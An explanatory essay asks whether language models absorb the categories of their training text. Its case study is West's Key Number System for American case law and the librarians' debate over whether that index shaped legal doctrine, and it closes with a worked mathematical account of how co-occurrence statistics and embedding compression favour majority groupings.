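# Do AI models inherit the categories of their training data? The case of legal indexing

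## What is a classification scheme, and what would it mean for a model to inherit one?

A classification scheme is a fixed set of headings for sorting the items in a field. Library catalogues sort books this way, and legal digests sort points of law. People who use a scheme for long enough may start to think in its terms. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from text that such people wrote, so they might pick up the scheme's groupings too. American law makes a good starting case because its lawyers have had the same index to court decisions, West Publishing's Key Number System, for more than a century.

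Daniel Dabney, whose job was to explain that system to outsiders, gave an example in 2007 that Custer (2010) retells in *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts Versus the Facts of Empirical Research*. A man buys a dog and then finds that it is mangy. The seller refuses to take it back, so the man asks his brother-in-law, a lawyer. The brother-in-law thinks about the "implied warranty of merchantability" and hardly about the dog. This warranty is a promise, which the law reads into a merchant's sale, that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. He looks under the topic "Sales" at the key numbers for "Warranties".

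Custer, a law librarian, thought of "dogs" instead. The Descriptive Word Index, a list of everyday and legal words that points into the scheme, soon took him to Animals 1.5(4), "Animals as property; status: Dogs", and he found some pertinent cases there too. Neither man made a mistake. But lawyers argue from precedent, and the two headings put different precedents on the desk. Under Sales the dog sits with other faulty goods. Under Animals it sits with other dogs, whatever the quarrel about them was. (Custer's very first idea was to use no heading at all. He searched the full text of West's database for "dog" near "sale" along with "defective", which brought up over thirty cases, and 134 once he had added synonyms such as "unfit" and "faulty". Whether "dog law" is a real subject was a further point of dispute between the two.)

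### Schemes, partitions and ontologies

Colorado Lawyer's *Westlaw's Key Number System* describes the online version of West's scheme as a list of more than 450 topics, each with subtopics, some of which divide again. Editors use the scheme to file headnotes, the publisher's short summaries of single points of law in a court opinion. Dabney, whom Custer quotes, thought of any such scheme as essentially "a closed list of the salient ideas" in the writings it covers. Because the list is closed, an editor with an unusual case has to file it under an existing entry, at least until somebody changes the list.

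A partition is the way a classification scheme divides items into groups. The headings can change without changing the partition. If a publisher renames "Sales" as "Commerce", or translates the whole index into Italian, the same items are still grouped together. (In mathematics, the groups of a partition can't overlap. In law they can, since one opinion may yield several headnotes under several topics.) Two publishers can also partition the same material differently. In *The Relevance of Results Generated by Human Indexing and Computer Algorithms*, Mart (2010) took ten pairs of matching headnotes from important federal and California cases, one of each pair from West and one from its competitor LexisNexis. She followed each headnote through its publisher's classification and found different sets of cases. Ten pairs is a small sample, but each pair had the same starting point, so the differences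 came from the classification systems.

"Ontology" is a more confusing term because philosophers and computer scientists use it differently. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, and *an* ontology is a particular account of what exists. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, describes an ontology in this sense as a system of categories that accounts for a certain vision of the world. Aristotle's ontology is the same in Greek as in English. In computer science, an ontology is a vocabulary that an engineer builds, together with explicit assumptions about what the words mean, usually written in formal logic so that software can reason with them. In this sense, an English ontology and an Italian one are different even if they divide the world identically. Guarino calls what they share a "conceptualization".

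According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, a computer scientist cares less about what ultimately exists than about what a program has to assume exists to do its job. How formal the resulting ontology must be is partly a matter of taste. The reference entry *Ontology (Definition)* counts even a plain glossary as an ontology if a search service offers it for phrasing queries, while the Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats such a list as just a glossary, despite the grander name.

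Engineers write ontologies, but nobody wrote one for a chatbot, so for models the word must mean something closer to what philosophers mean by it: the kinds of things that a person, a text or a model treats as existing, and how those kinds relate. Guarino warns that two systems can share a vocabulary and still fail to agree, because they attach it to different conceptualizations. A chatbot shares nearly everybody's vocabulary, so its fluent use of "warranty" is little evidence of which things it treats as alike.

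### How a language model learns

A language model starts out as a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, software has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) again and again across an enormous quantity of text, each time adjusting the numbers so that the actual next token would have been slightly more probable. The model learns whatever helps it predict the next token, without anyone telling it what a warranty is. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Taxonomies*, a study of how models learn categories, that models acquire most of their knowledge of what things mean at this stage.

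Post-training covers what developers do after pretraining to make the model useful and well behaved. In a common version, people compare several candidate answers and software adjusts the model towards the ones they preferred. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many others, describes improvements in capability as coming increasingly from post-training. So a model could still pick up a classification scheme during post-training even if the scheme left no trace in the pretraining text.

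A label is an answer that somebody attached to an item in advance, such as "Sales" on the mangy-dog dispute, or "better" on one of two chatbot replies. Pretraining on ordinary text doesn't need labels, since the next word serves as the answer.

A model turns each word, text or thing into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Similar items usually get similar lists, so researchers can measure how close "dog" is to "cat", or one warranty case to another. This is the nearest thing a model has to a position on a shelf, but it differs from filing because closeness comes in degrees. A researcher who wants groups has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

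### A missing subject, a slanted judgment, a hidden distinction

People can mean several things at once by "bias" in AI. *TaxCE* (2026), which presents a method for using language models to build taxonomies from large document collections, gives a fairly typical warning that the results may inherit biases from the model, such as culturally skewed category names or too little room for minority viewpoints. Its advice to review the results is sensible, especially when a company will use the taxonomy to route complaints or moderate content. But skewed names and missing viewpoints are different faults, and a taxonomy could have neither and still divide its field badly.

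Suppose a chatbot gives poor advice about the mangy dog. Its training data may have held hardly any disputes about animals, in which case more data should help. Or the data may have held plenty, but the model favours sellers and treats buyers as fussy, in which case that bias needs correcting. A less obvious possibility is that the data is ample and the judgment fair, but the model has learned to treat a dog as goods, along with toasters and used cars. It will then handle the refund competently but may never mention that the dog needs a vet while the two men argue, because the category doesn't separate goods that can suffer from goods that can't. More cases filed the same way would only entrench that grouping.

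Inherited categories are a problem of this last kind. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Ontologies in Design*. In their view, most critics of language models examine values, such as whether an output is fair to some group, or gaps in the data, and seldom examine the assumptions about what exists that are built into a model. The paper's example is a tree that a chatbot draws without roots, whichever country the user comes from.

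Every classification scheme saves work by hiding some distinctions, so a hidden distinction is a fault only relative to a purpose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, software that warns of bad drug interactions may need very few concepts from chemistry, while software for synthesising drugs may have no concept of an interaction. Each is adequate for its own job but not for the other's. A general-purpose chatbot has no single job, so it is hard to say in advance which hidden distinctions will matter.

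The faults also reinforce one another. Dabney, as quoted by Custer, thought that leaving an idea out of a scheme can itself make the idea harder to consider. If so, people will write less about it, and a distinction that the headings at first only hid will later be missing from the data itself.

### Four routes from an index to a model

A model can inherit a classification scheme most directly by training on explicit labels. A developer could take a large set of headnotes with their key numbers and train a model to predict the number from the text. The model succeeds to the extent that it reproduces West's classification, so a specialised tool trained this way has West's categories by design.

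Text can also carry a scheme without containing any of its headings, if the people who wrote it thought in the scheme's terms. A Kansas lawyer replying to Custer's survey of research habits wrote that if precedent has one true organisation, "we're inherently going to think in terms of that structure". Such a lawyer will cite warranty cases alongside other warranty cases, not the dog cases, and a model trained on the resulting briefs will be exposed to that grouping even if the briefs contain no key numbers. However, this was one remark among 121 replies, and Custer read the survey as a whole as evidence that the index does not shape lawyers' thinking in this way.

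A classification scheme's effect on which cases are selected is harder to notice. Silverstein (2016), in *Using the West Key Number System*, recommends that legal scholars use the key numbers to collect and code cases, and demonstrates the method on disputes about how to interpret contracts. The method is practical, but it misses relevant cases that West's editors filed elsewhere, unless the scholar finds them some other way. One can reasonably infer that anyone who assembled a model's training data by heading would miss cases in the same way, on a larger scale.

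Tests and rating guides can pass on a classification scheme late in training. If the answer key to a legal AI exam lists "Sales" for the mangy dog, a model that answers "Animals" loses the mark, and developers who train towards the exam will train the model to stop giving that answer. Human ratings can have the same effect without an answer key. Haghighi and colleagues point out that the usual methods of learning from human preferences offer raters only a limited set of options. If a rater is shown two replies that both treat the dog as goods, the rater can't choose one that doesn't.

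The most important route surely varies with the model. For a general chatbot, a reasonable guess is the text itself, because there is so much of it. That route is also the hardest to check, since the data has no headings to search for.

### Knowing a scheme and generalising by it

"The model has inherited the scheme" can mean two things. The weak claim is that the model can describe the scheme and apply it when asked. If asked where West would file the mangy dog case, it answers "Sales", perhaps with the right subtopic. The strong claim is that the model generalises by the scheme without being asked to. When it learns something new about one item, it extends it to the other items under that heading. A historian of science can explain the four humours without sorting patients by them, so the weak claim gives very little support to the strong one.

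Evidence for the weak claim is fairly easy to get. A tester gives the model headnotes that it can't have seen and compares its headings with the editors'. The fresh headnotes matter, because a model might otherwise be reciting. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, show how much can hide behind a correct recitation. They ask whether a model has memorised a fact about a category ("airplanes are fast"), whether it extends the fact where it should (red airplanes), and whether it adjusts when the context bears on it (airplanes with broken engines). Their score for a word $y$ after a prompt $x$ is

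$$G(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_{\max}\mid x),$$

where $y_{\max}$ is the word that the model finds most probable. The score is zero when "fast" is the model's top choice and falls below zero as other words overtake it. A model that handles the category well should score "fast" highest after a helpful context such as strong engines, a little lower after plain "airplanes" or "red airplanes", lower again after broken engines, and lowest after "slow airplanes".

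Across 199 pairs of a category and a feature, the larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant detail. The smallest model in the Pythia family, a series of open research models, passed that comparison 71.4% of the time, and two of the larger ones passed 95.5% of the time. Larger models did worse on the comparison between a helpful context and the plain statement, where the pass rate fell from 81.9% for the smallest to about 50%, which is chance, for the largest models tested. Mun and colleagues suspect that big models memorise the bare rule too firmly. Some of the fall may also be a ceiling effect, since scores can't exceed zero and a helpful context can add little when the plain statement already scores close to that. Either way, a model could state that defective animals belong under Warranties, extend this correctly to cats, and still wrongly apply it to a dog that was a gift.

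The strong claim needs a different kind of test, which psychologists call property induction. People who are told that robins have sesamoid bones are far more likely to expect them in sparrows than in whales. Similarly, one could teach a model an invented rule, such as that the buyer of a mangy dog must complain within nine days, and then ask about other disputes without mentioning any index. The model is grouping by Sales if it extends the deadline to a used car with bad brakes, and by Animals if it extends it to a dog that bit the postman.

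Even a clear result there wouldn't by itself show inheritance. A competent lawyer would also extend the rule to the used car, with or without an index, because both transactions are sales. The model's grouping and the West editors' grouping might match only because both reflect the same fact about the world. To show inheritance, an experimenter needs the scheme to be the only possible source of the grouping. Sobotka and colleagues use nonsense words for their entities and properties, so the model can't have learned about them before, and two entities are alike only in the properties the training sentences give them. The experimenters then teach the model a new property for one entity, withhold it from that entity's nearest relative, and test whether the model predicts it for the relative more strongly than it predicts properties that belong to entities in other groups.

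Nobody has that much control with a real scheme. The best substitute is to look at where the scheme differs from other sensible ways of dividing the field, and see which division the model follows. If possible, researchers would also train a second model on text that follows a different scheme, and check that its generalisations change to match.

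## Did West's index shape American legal doctrine?

For most of a century, American lawyers shared one dominant index to court decisions, West's, so there is no control group of lawyers who worked without it. Law librarians have argued since the 1980s about whether the index shaped the law, mostly from its design and a few examples. The only survey in the dispute is a small one from 2010.

### From an opinion to a key number and back

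When a court publishes an opinion, an editor at West writes a headnote for each legal issue in it. The editor gives each headnote one or more topics and, within each topic, a key number. Stanford Law School's *Case Finding and Advanced Searching Strategies*, a guide for students, says the scheme covers more than 98,000 legal issues and traces one of them, 349k28, down the hierarchy. Topic 349 is Searches and Seizures. Below it comes "In General", then "Persons, Places, and Things Protected", which includes number 28, "Abandoned, surrendered, or disclaimed items". A headnote about whether police may search a bag that a suspect threw over a fence would probably go there.

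A headnote can be filed under several key numbers. In the guide's other example, *United States v. Johnson*, the third headnote appears twice under Obstructing Justice, at the number for offences relating to witnesses and at the number for tampering in general.

A lawyer with a similar case looks up the number, or clicks on it, and finds the other headnotes that editors have filed under it. (Westlaw, the online version, shows only those from the same jurisdiction unless the lawyer changes the setting.) The lawyer reads some of the cases and cites the best in a brief. The judge reads the brief and cites some of the same cases in a new opinion. West's editors then index that opinion too.

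If the index shapes doctrine, it most likely does so through a loop. Lawyers cite the cases under one key number together, judges come to treat them as a line of authority, and the next editor has one more reason to file the next case with them. A case filed under another number is less likely to become part of that line. But the loop can break at any step. The judge may remember the missing case, the other side may find it another way, or the lawyer may never open the digest. Much of the dispute is about how often the loop breaks.

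John B. West's company grew out of the *Syllabi*, a publication he started in 1876. By 1879, according to ABA Journal's *John B. West brings case law to lawyers with the Syllabi*, he had a regional reporter that covered Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska and the Dakota Territory. Other publishers selected the decisions they thought important, but West printed nearly every case in the places he covered. The company announced its "American Digest Classification Scheme" in 1887. Daniel Dabney, a West employee, dates the Key Number System to 1908.

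*Collapse of the Structure of the Legal Research Universe* (Berring, 1994) explains why West needed an index once he printed every decision. Daniel Webster had probably read every published American appellate decision and kept them in order in his head, but West published too many for anyone to do that. West was a salesman with no training in law or libraries, so he bought the rights to the best existing subject classification and had experts revise it.

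Print made West's choice of categories hard to undo. Berring, a law professor and librarian at Berkeley, compares the digest to his son's baseball cards, which the boy could arrange by team or by position, but only one way at a time. A headnote might appear at two places in the digest, but the volumes still had a single order, and a rival who wanted a different one would have had to process the whole body of American cases again. Separate digests existed for some states and courts, but no competitor matched West's scale.

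### The argument that lawyers came to think in headings

Berring mainly argues that American lawyers forgot that anyone had chosen the categories. The digest had seven main divisions: Persons, Property, Contracts, Torts, Crimes, Remedies and Government. These roughly match the first-year courses that Christopher Columbus Langdell set up at Harvard in the 1870s, which most American law schools still teach. Students who had learned law in those categories found the same ones in the library, and in Berring's view they soon seemed natural.

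*Legal Research and the World of Thinkable Thoughts* (Berring, 2000) supports this with work on medical classifications by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who wrote that "good, usable systems disappear almost by definition." They observed that people who build a classification often make choices for clerical convenience or to settle a quarrel, and that later users don't see that a choice was made.

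Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic, legal scholars associated with critical race theory, made a political version of the argument in *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?*, first published in 1989. They argued that commercial indexing tools, namely the Library of Congress subject headings, the Index to Legal Periodicals and West's digest, make reform "difficult even to imagine". Harker (2021) explains in *Invisible Hands and the Triple (Quadruple?) Helix Dilemma* that they compared the three tools to the double helix of DNA because the tools replicate the ideas already in them. A lawyer who wants to change the law searches under headings drawn from older law, finds older law, and argues from it.

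They returned to the subject in 2007, when lawyers did most of their searching on computers. *An Introduction to "Critical Legal Research"* (Wheeler, 2021), which opened a Boston University symposium in their honour, reports that they found many of the same constraints in electronic search. Lawyers type in concepts they already know, so old habits of thought can persist without the printed volumes.

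*Rodrigo's Reappraisal*, Delgado and Stefancic's own contribution to the symposium (2021), is a dialogue between a professor and a fictional friend called Rodrigo. The two speakers agree that people first want something and then look for words and concepts that will help them get it. This idea fits awkwardly with the original thesis. If they are right, an index does less to cause conservative law than to help lawyers who already want it. A reformer with a strong enough desire should be able to search around the headings, although it might take longer.

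Dabney's account gives the clearest mechanism. He starts from literary warrant, the rule that an indexer creates a heading only for a subject already in the literature. Indexers, he wrote, "do not anticipate subjects that might exist or even ought to exist". Here the literature is case law, which is backward-looking because it rests on precedent, so any conservative bias in the scheme comes from the cases. This argument has the law shaping the index, but Dabney also wrote that an idea with no place in the scheme "becomes an unthinkable thought", and that the system matters to the law because lawyers learn from it which questions are important.

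Custer thinks Dabney contradicts himself, since literary warrant limits the scheme's headings to what appears in the cases, but a closed list limits them to those already in the scheme. The contradiction mostly disappears if the list can change over time. Suppose courts start to decide cases about a new kind of injury. Editors file the first few headnotes under old headings because there are no others. If the cases keep coming, the editors eventually have the warrant for a new heading and add one. On this reading, "unthinkable" is too strong. The idea is harder to find until the heading is added, and what matters is how long that takes.

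The wait for a new heading could also prolong itself. While the early cases sit under five different headings, few lawyers will notice that they belong together, so fewer clients will bring such claims, and West will take longer to add a new heading. This is speculation until somebody measures it, but this version of the thesis is the hardest to dismiss on general grounds.

Accounts differ on how quickly the headings change. Berring says that West added new topics only when major changes forced it to, and then only after many years. Thomson Reuters (2022), which now owns West and has sued a start-up for training an AI on its headnotes, praises the system's "continuous adaptation". Both could be right if the 400-odd topics stay the same while editors revise the numbers beneath them. John West himself expected the headings to change. In a 1909 passage that Custer quotes, he wrote that the digest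 no longer needed a title for Piracy, and that earlier lawyers had not needed Street Railways or Telegraphs and Telephones.

### Doctrines that the headings may have split or delayed

The thesis would be easier to judge with an example of a doctrine that developed late because of how West classified cases. Berring offers civil rights law and feminist jurisprudence, which he says West split among existing categories. The digest plausibly did this to civil rights law. Cases about a restaurant that turned away Black customers and a court that kept Black citizens off juries could easily appear under different topics, and a lawyer reading one topic would not see the other case. But Berring names no argument that a court missed as a result. Civil rights lawyers won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, when print digests were still standard. They might have won sooner with a better index, but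 the example provides no evidence of this.

Feminist jurisprudence is a weaker example because it is a body of theory found mainly in journals and books. Any digest that indexes only court decisions would leave most of it out, regardless of the publisher. Dabney raised the possibility of adding law reviews to the system, and Custer liked the suggestion, partly because new ideas tend to appear in them first.

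Delgado and Stefancic's examples from 2021 are mostly hypothetical. They imagine a lawyer who fights evictions from public housing and keeps finding arguments that landlords have already learned to answer. A heading such as "housing developments—resistance to" might help, but doesn't exist. They also discuss a real dispute over Mexican American studies in Tucson's schools, and wonder whether an indexer would file it under un-American curricula or under remedies for discrimination. A judge had struck down the law against the programme by then, so the case's heading could affect only later cases.

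Harker points to an existing heading, "Parentage and legitimacy in general", under the topic Parent and Child. The wording carries a judgment about children born outside marriage, but that judgment was part of the law long before West adopted it. The heading is therefore evidence that the index preserved an existing legal judgment, but it is little help in determining whether the index changed the law.

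### Schanck's objections and the Kansas survey

Peter Schanck, a law librarian, argued in 1990 that key numbers and headnotes had "little or no impact" on the content of American law. He reasoned that lawyers use several research tools, that some never use digests, that most search for facts more than doctrines, and that those who do use digests soon forget their structure and read the cases.

To test these claims, Custer mailed a questionnaire to 526 lawyers in Douglas County, Kansas. Of the 121 who replied, 31 taught law and the rest practised it or did not say. All but three used more than one research tool. Fifty-six respondents (46%) used West's digests, but only seventeen (14%) did so frequently. Custer concluded that Schanck was right and that the digest played a minor role.

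The answers fit Schanck's description of how lawyers search. They are weaker evidence that the index has no influence, because several of the escape routes lead back to it:

- **More than one tool.** A second tool need not bring a second scheme. Stanford's guide shows a section on patents in *Corpus Juris Secundum*, a legal encyclopaedia, that opens with references to key numbers.
- **Facts before doctrines.** Of the 56 digest users, 20 preferred the Descriptive Word Index, 5 preferred to work down through the topics, and 31 used both. But the word index sends everyone to West's headings in the end, as it did Custer.
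- **Forgetting the structure.** Thirty-eight of the 56 said that they scanned all or most of the cases under several key numbers. A lawyer can ignore the labels while doing this and still read only the cases that the labels brought together.

Custer also asked whether respondents thought first of the names of first-year courses when they thought of areas of law. Forty-one of 99 said yes. He treats this as a defeat for Dabney, since most said no. But the result is hard to interpret, because neither answer shows whether West influenced the respondent. Someone can divide the world into contracts and torts without thinking of a course called Contracts, and someone who does think of the course probably got the category from law school.

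Custer's survey also has more ordinary problems. He regretted not asking what kind of research people were doing. He admitted that some respondents may have counted other publishers' digests as West's, and that others may have used West's classification online without realising it. Fewer than a quarter of the lawyers he wrote to replied, all from one county.

The survey's timing is a more serious problem, because Berring's claim is about lawyers who had only paper, roughly from the 1880s to the 1970s, and about the doctrines that they and their judges built. Of Custer's 121 respondents, 100 used at least one online source. A lawyer in 2009 who never opens a digest may still be working with categories that an earlier generation took from one. Custer's survey can't show whether this happened, so his conclusion that the Key Number System does not influence the law goes well beyond his data.

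One reply does bear on the earlier period. A lawyer who had practised since 1948 and always researched in print had found Hatcher's Digest the most useful for Kansas law. This is only one person's experience, but it shows that West's scheme was not the only one lawyers used.

### Was there "dog law" before full-text search?

Full-text search lets a lawyer find every opinion that contains a given word, regardless of what an editor thought the case was about. Dabney worried that this would produce subjects with no legal substance. "Free text makes dog law possible," he wrote, and he suspected that full-text search had contributed a good deal to a 1988 self-help book called *Dog Law*.

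Custer looked for older dog law and found many examples, including a 1927 annotation on the constitutionality of "dog laws" and a 1902 collection of curious cases that described the status of dogs as well established. More than eighty law review articles had used the phrase before 1980. Custer is clearly right about the phrase's history.

Some of his examples don't address Dabney's claim, however. The Maine dog law of 1877 and Wisconsin's revised dog law of 1921 were statutes about dogs, whereas Dabney meant the habit of grouping sales, injuries and inheritances together because each involves a dog. English treatises of 1888 and 1893 on the law relating to dogs are closer to what he meant. Dabney could still argue that full-text search made such groupings easier and more common. Neither man counted them over time, so this more modest claim remains open.

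They also argued about "chattel", the legal term for movable property. Dabney said that no search query could capture the concept, because an almost unlimited number of words might stand for it. Custer searched for the word and got more than 10,000 hits. This doesn't really answer Dabney, because the search would miss an opinion about the sale of a piano that never uses the word "chattel", whereas an editor could file it correctly.

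The Key Number System itself had a place for dogs under Animals, so dog law can hardly have been one of its unthinkable thoughts.

### Rival causes, and what can be known

Casebooks, treatises and the courts divided the law in much the same way as West, and some of them did so first. William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, which became the standard law book in early America, gave English common law a clear structure. Berring traces Langdell's courses to Blackstone, and West's divisions to both. He writes in his 2000 essay that the three "became entangled into one system".

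That makes his historical story more convincing but his causal claim harder to test. If the digest and the first-year curriculum both descend from Blackstone, they would match even if no lawyer had ever learned anything from a digest, so the match is weaker evidence of West's power than it first seemed.

An experiment on legal research suggests that treatises and encyclopaedias may have mattered more than the digest. In *The Challenges of Using Electronic Resources to Solve Ill-Structured Legal Problems*, some participants could use only print and others worked electronically. Secondary sources, which explain the law instead of stating it, made up 88% of what the print group consulted and 22% of what the electronic group consulted. If lawyers in the print era did research much like the print group, they got much of their sense of which cases belong together from writers who had already arranged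 them. The influence of these writers can't be fully separated from that of West's index, since some of their books carried its key numbers.

Critics often blame West for lawyers' habit of hunting for a matching precedent and neglecting principles. Richard Danner, a law librarian at Duke, found the same complaint about "case-lawyers" in English journals of the late 1820s, half a century before the *Syllabi* (Danner 2016). So the habit did not begin with West, although a national index surely made it easier.

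Some people still recognized that the categories were a choice. *James DeWitt Andrews* (Danner, 2017) describes how a New York lawyer spent years in the early twentieth century trying to give American law a new classification. He worked through the American Bar Association and involved Roscoe Pound and William Howard Taft, who supported him at some times and opposed him at others. His plans ended when the American Law Institute was founded in 1923. Custer quotes another writer who complained in 1935 that digests rested on "historical accident, intuition, or editorial caprice". These people had a special interest in classification, and the average practitioner may have been less curious. Still, Berring's description of a scheme that its users could not see needs some qualification.

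Danner has been careful about whether West's index shaped doctrine. In a 2007 review of Berring's work, which Legal History Blog's *Danner on Berring on Legal Information and American Legal Culture* (2007) summarises, he credited Berring with inspiring a wide literature and thought that Schanck's objections called for more research into how the form of legal information affects lawyers' thinking. His later article on the digest, announced in Legal Informatics Blog's *Danner* (2014), is subtitled "What Can We Know?" and examines the legal world in which lawyers first came to depend on the digest.

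West's index probably affected which precedents lawyers found, especially when they had few other search tools. The evidence that courts reached different rules as a result is much weaker. No one in the dispute has identified a doctrine whose history would be hard to explain without the digest.

West's reclassifications may offer better evidence. When West moves a group of cases from one topic to another, the cases stay the same but appear beside different ones. If judges then begin to cite the moved cases together with those now listed beside them, the index probably had something to do with it. A historian could also compare states where a local digest competed with West's and states where none did. *Common Law Evolution and Judicial Impact in the Age of Information* (Whalen, Uzzi and Mukherjee, 2017) already treats citations as a record of how the common law evolves, so citation data are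 available for this work.

The index's influence is easier to see in legal scholarship. Silverstein wanted to know whether courts that look beyond a contract's wording attract more litigation than courts that stick to it. He left all the coding of his 8,113 contract cases to West's editors, and he found no significant difference on thirteen of fourteen measures. Whether that result is right depends partly on what the editors considered a dispute about interpretation.

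### What changed when lawyers stopped browsing

Early full-text search gave the searcher a lot of control. Mart, in *Benefits and Limits of Human Classification*, calls it transparent because the computer looks for exactly what a person tells it to. Even so, Berring thought the old categories hardly faded at first, because the judges who wrote the opinions still thought in the old terms, and a good searcher had to guess the words a judge would use.

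Kuh argues in *Electronically Manufactured Law* that researchers who work electronically are nonetheless guided less by the key system than print researchers were. Custer's figures are consistent with this. Of the 91 respondents who searched for cases on Westlaw, 52 used free text and 25 used the digest. By 2000 Berring himself believed that the old conceptual universe was dying and that students raised on internet search engines would find it irrelevant.

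Search engines that rank their results created a different problem, because lawyers no longer know why one case comes first. Mart had used ten pairs of headnotes to show how differently two publishers can file the same point. Mart later compared competing legal databases in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017) and called the results "a testament to the variability of human problem-solving". According to Harker, the people who built the systems profoundly influenced what they return.

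Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case may now start from different precedents, depending on which research service their firms pay for. This counts against the idea that lawyers still share a single universe of thinkable thoughts. However, the lawyers did not choose this kind of diversity, and they will not notice it unless they run the same search on both services.

The older categories are still in use, though. Harker quotes Mart's finding that Westlaw's algorithm uses the Key Number System and the headnotes, along with citation networks. LexisNexis's algorithms use a topical classification that the company has refined with machine learning since 1999. In Mart's judgment, both classifications reflect "a nineteenth-century worldview".

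Some systems also learn from their users. WestlawNext, a version of Westlaw from around 2010, tracked which documents people viewed, printed and saved, and used this to rank later results. Wheeler, in an earlier article that Harker quotes, thought this would usually help but could bury the obscure case that a reformer needs. Delgado and Stefancic had a similar worry about editors' headings.

Berring was right that lawyers would stop browsing the digest, but its classification scheme is still in use. A lawyer who types a plain question into Westlaw may get an answer that key numbers helped to rank, without seeing any key numbers. So asking whether a lawyer uses West's digests, Custer's simplest question, no longer shows whether the scheme could influence that lawyer.

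## How could groupings in text become groupings in a model?

Most of the text that a general chatbot learns from contains no key numbers. If West's groupings still reach the model, they must do so through the words lawyers use, especially which words appear near each other. A lawyer who thinks of the mangy dog as defective goods will write "dog" near "warranty" and "merchantable", while one who thinks of it as an animal will write "dog" near "bite" and "owner". Researchers can build a simple model of word meaning from counts of such pairings alone, and they can derive mathematically which groupings that model will learn.

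### Counting neighbours

Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other in text, compared with chance. The comparison with chance matters because "the" appears near almost everything. Let $P_i$ be the probability that a randomly chosen word is word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is $i$ and $j$. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from that:

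$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij}=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two words appear near each other as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. Suppose "warranty" makes up one word in 1,000 of a set of briefs, and "merchantability" one in 10,000. By chance, they would make up one nearby pair in ten million. If they actually make up one in 100,000, the ratio is 100, and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 4.6.

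PMI misbehaves for words that never meet, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, therefore use a tamer relative of it,

$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which is −2 for words that never meet, 0 at chance, and close to 2 for words that are nearly inseparable. Near chance it is almost the same number as PMI. For "warranty" and "merchantability" it would be 1.96.

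These tables matter because of word2vec, a 2013 method that gives every word a list of numbers called an embedding. It goes through a text, adjusting the embeddings until they predict each word's neighbours well. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that this roughly compresses the PMI table. Multiplying two words' embeddings together, number by number, and adding up the results gives approximately the words' PMI minus a constant. A full table for 10,000 words has 10,000 numbers per word, while an embedding might have a few hundred, so some of the table's detail is lost.

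### What compression keeps and loses

Which information is lost depends on the table's eigenvectors. In a square table of similarities between items, each item can be given a score. Each item's new score is then the sum of all the old scores, each weighted by how similar the item it belongs to is to the one being rescored. This usually changes the pattern of scores, but for a few patterns it multiplies every score by the same number. Such a pattern is an eigenvector, and the number is its eigenvalue. A pattern with positive scores for one group and negative scores for another has a large eigenvalue if items are similar within each group but not between groups. The eigenvalue therefore measures how strongly the table supports that division.

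To make embeddings with $d$ numbers, one keeps the $d$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. Word $i$'s number on pattern $\mu$ is its score $\Phi_{i\mu}$ times the square root of the eigenvalue $\Lambda_{\mu\mu}$:

$$W_{i\mu}=\Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{\Lambda_{\mu\mu}}.$$

The following example is the author's own, with invented numbers. Consider four disputes, in this order: someone sells a sick dog, someone sells a faulty car, a dog bites a person, a car injures a person. The first two share a doctrine (sales), and so do the last two (injuries). The dog cases share an object, and so do the car cases. Let pairs that share a doctrine have similarity $p$ and pairs that share an object have similarity $1-p$:

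$$\begin{pmatrix}1&p&1-p&0\\p&1&0&1-p\\1-p&0&1&p\\0&1-p&p&1\end{pmatrix}$$

We can think of $p$ as the share of writers who group cases by warranty, as the brother-in-law did, while the rest group them by dog, as Custer did. The table has four eigenvectors.

| Division | Scores | Eigenvalue | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | + + + + | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sale against injury | + + − − | 2p | 1.8 | 1 |
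| Dog against car | + − + − | 2 − 2p | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sick dog and car injury against the other two | + − − + | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(To check the sale-against-injury row, work out the sick dog's new score. It is $1+p-(1-p)$, or $2p$.)

If nine in ten writers group cases by doctrine, a two-dimensional embedding keeps the common pattern and the division between sale and injury. The sick dog and the faulty car then have exactly the same embedding. The sick dog is no closer to the dog bite than to the car injury, even though a tenth of the writers put the two dog cases together. Those writers are still in the data, but the embedding omits their grouping because it has a smaller eigenvalue than the grouping by doctrine.

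A three-dimensional embedding keeps everything in the table, but the dog/car division is faint. The sick dog is three times as far from the dog bite as from the faulty car. We can tell from the third number whether a case involves a dog, but that number hardly affects which cases count as alike. A minority grouping can therefore survive in a model with enough capacity and still have little effect on what the model does by default.

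At $p=0.5$ the two divisions tie. At $p=0.51$ the eigenvalues are 1.02 and 0.98, so a two-dimensional embedding would keep only sale against injury, the grouping used by a bare majority of the writers. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so they rarely have to keep one division and lose the other entirely, though they also have far more than four things to tell apart.

### Broad branches first

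Nava and Wyart used WordNet to test whether real text has groupings of this kind and whether real embeddings capture them. WordNet is a database of English that gathers words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets by the "is-a" relation. For example, owls come under birds, birds under animals, and animals under organisms. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in the resulting tree, so in a simple version "bird" is one step from "animal" and two from "fish".

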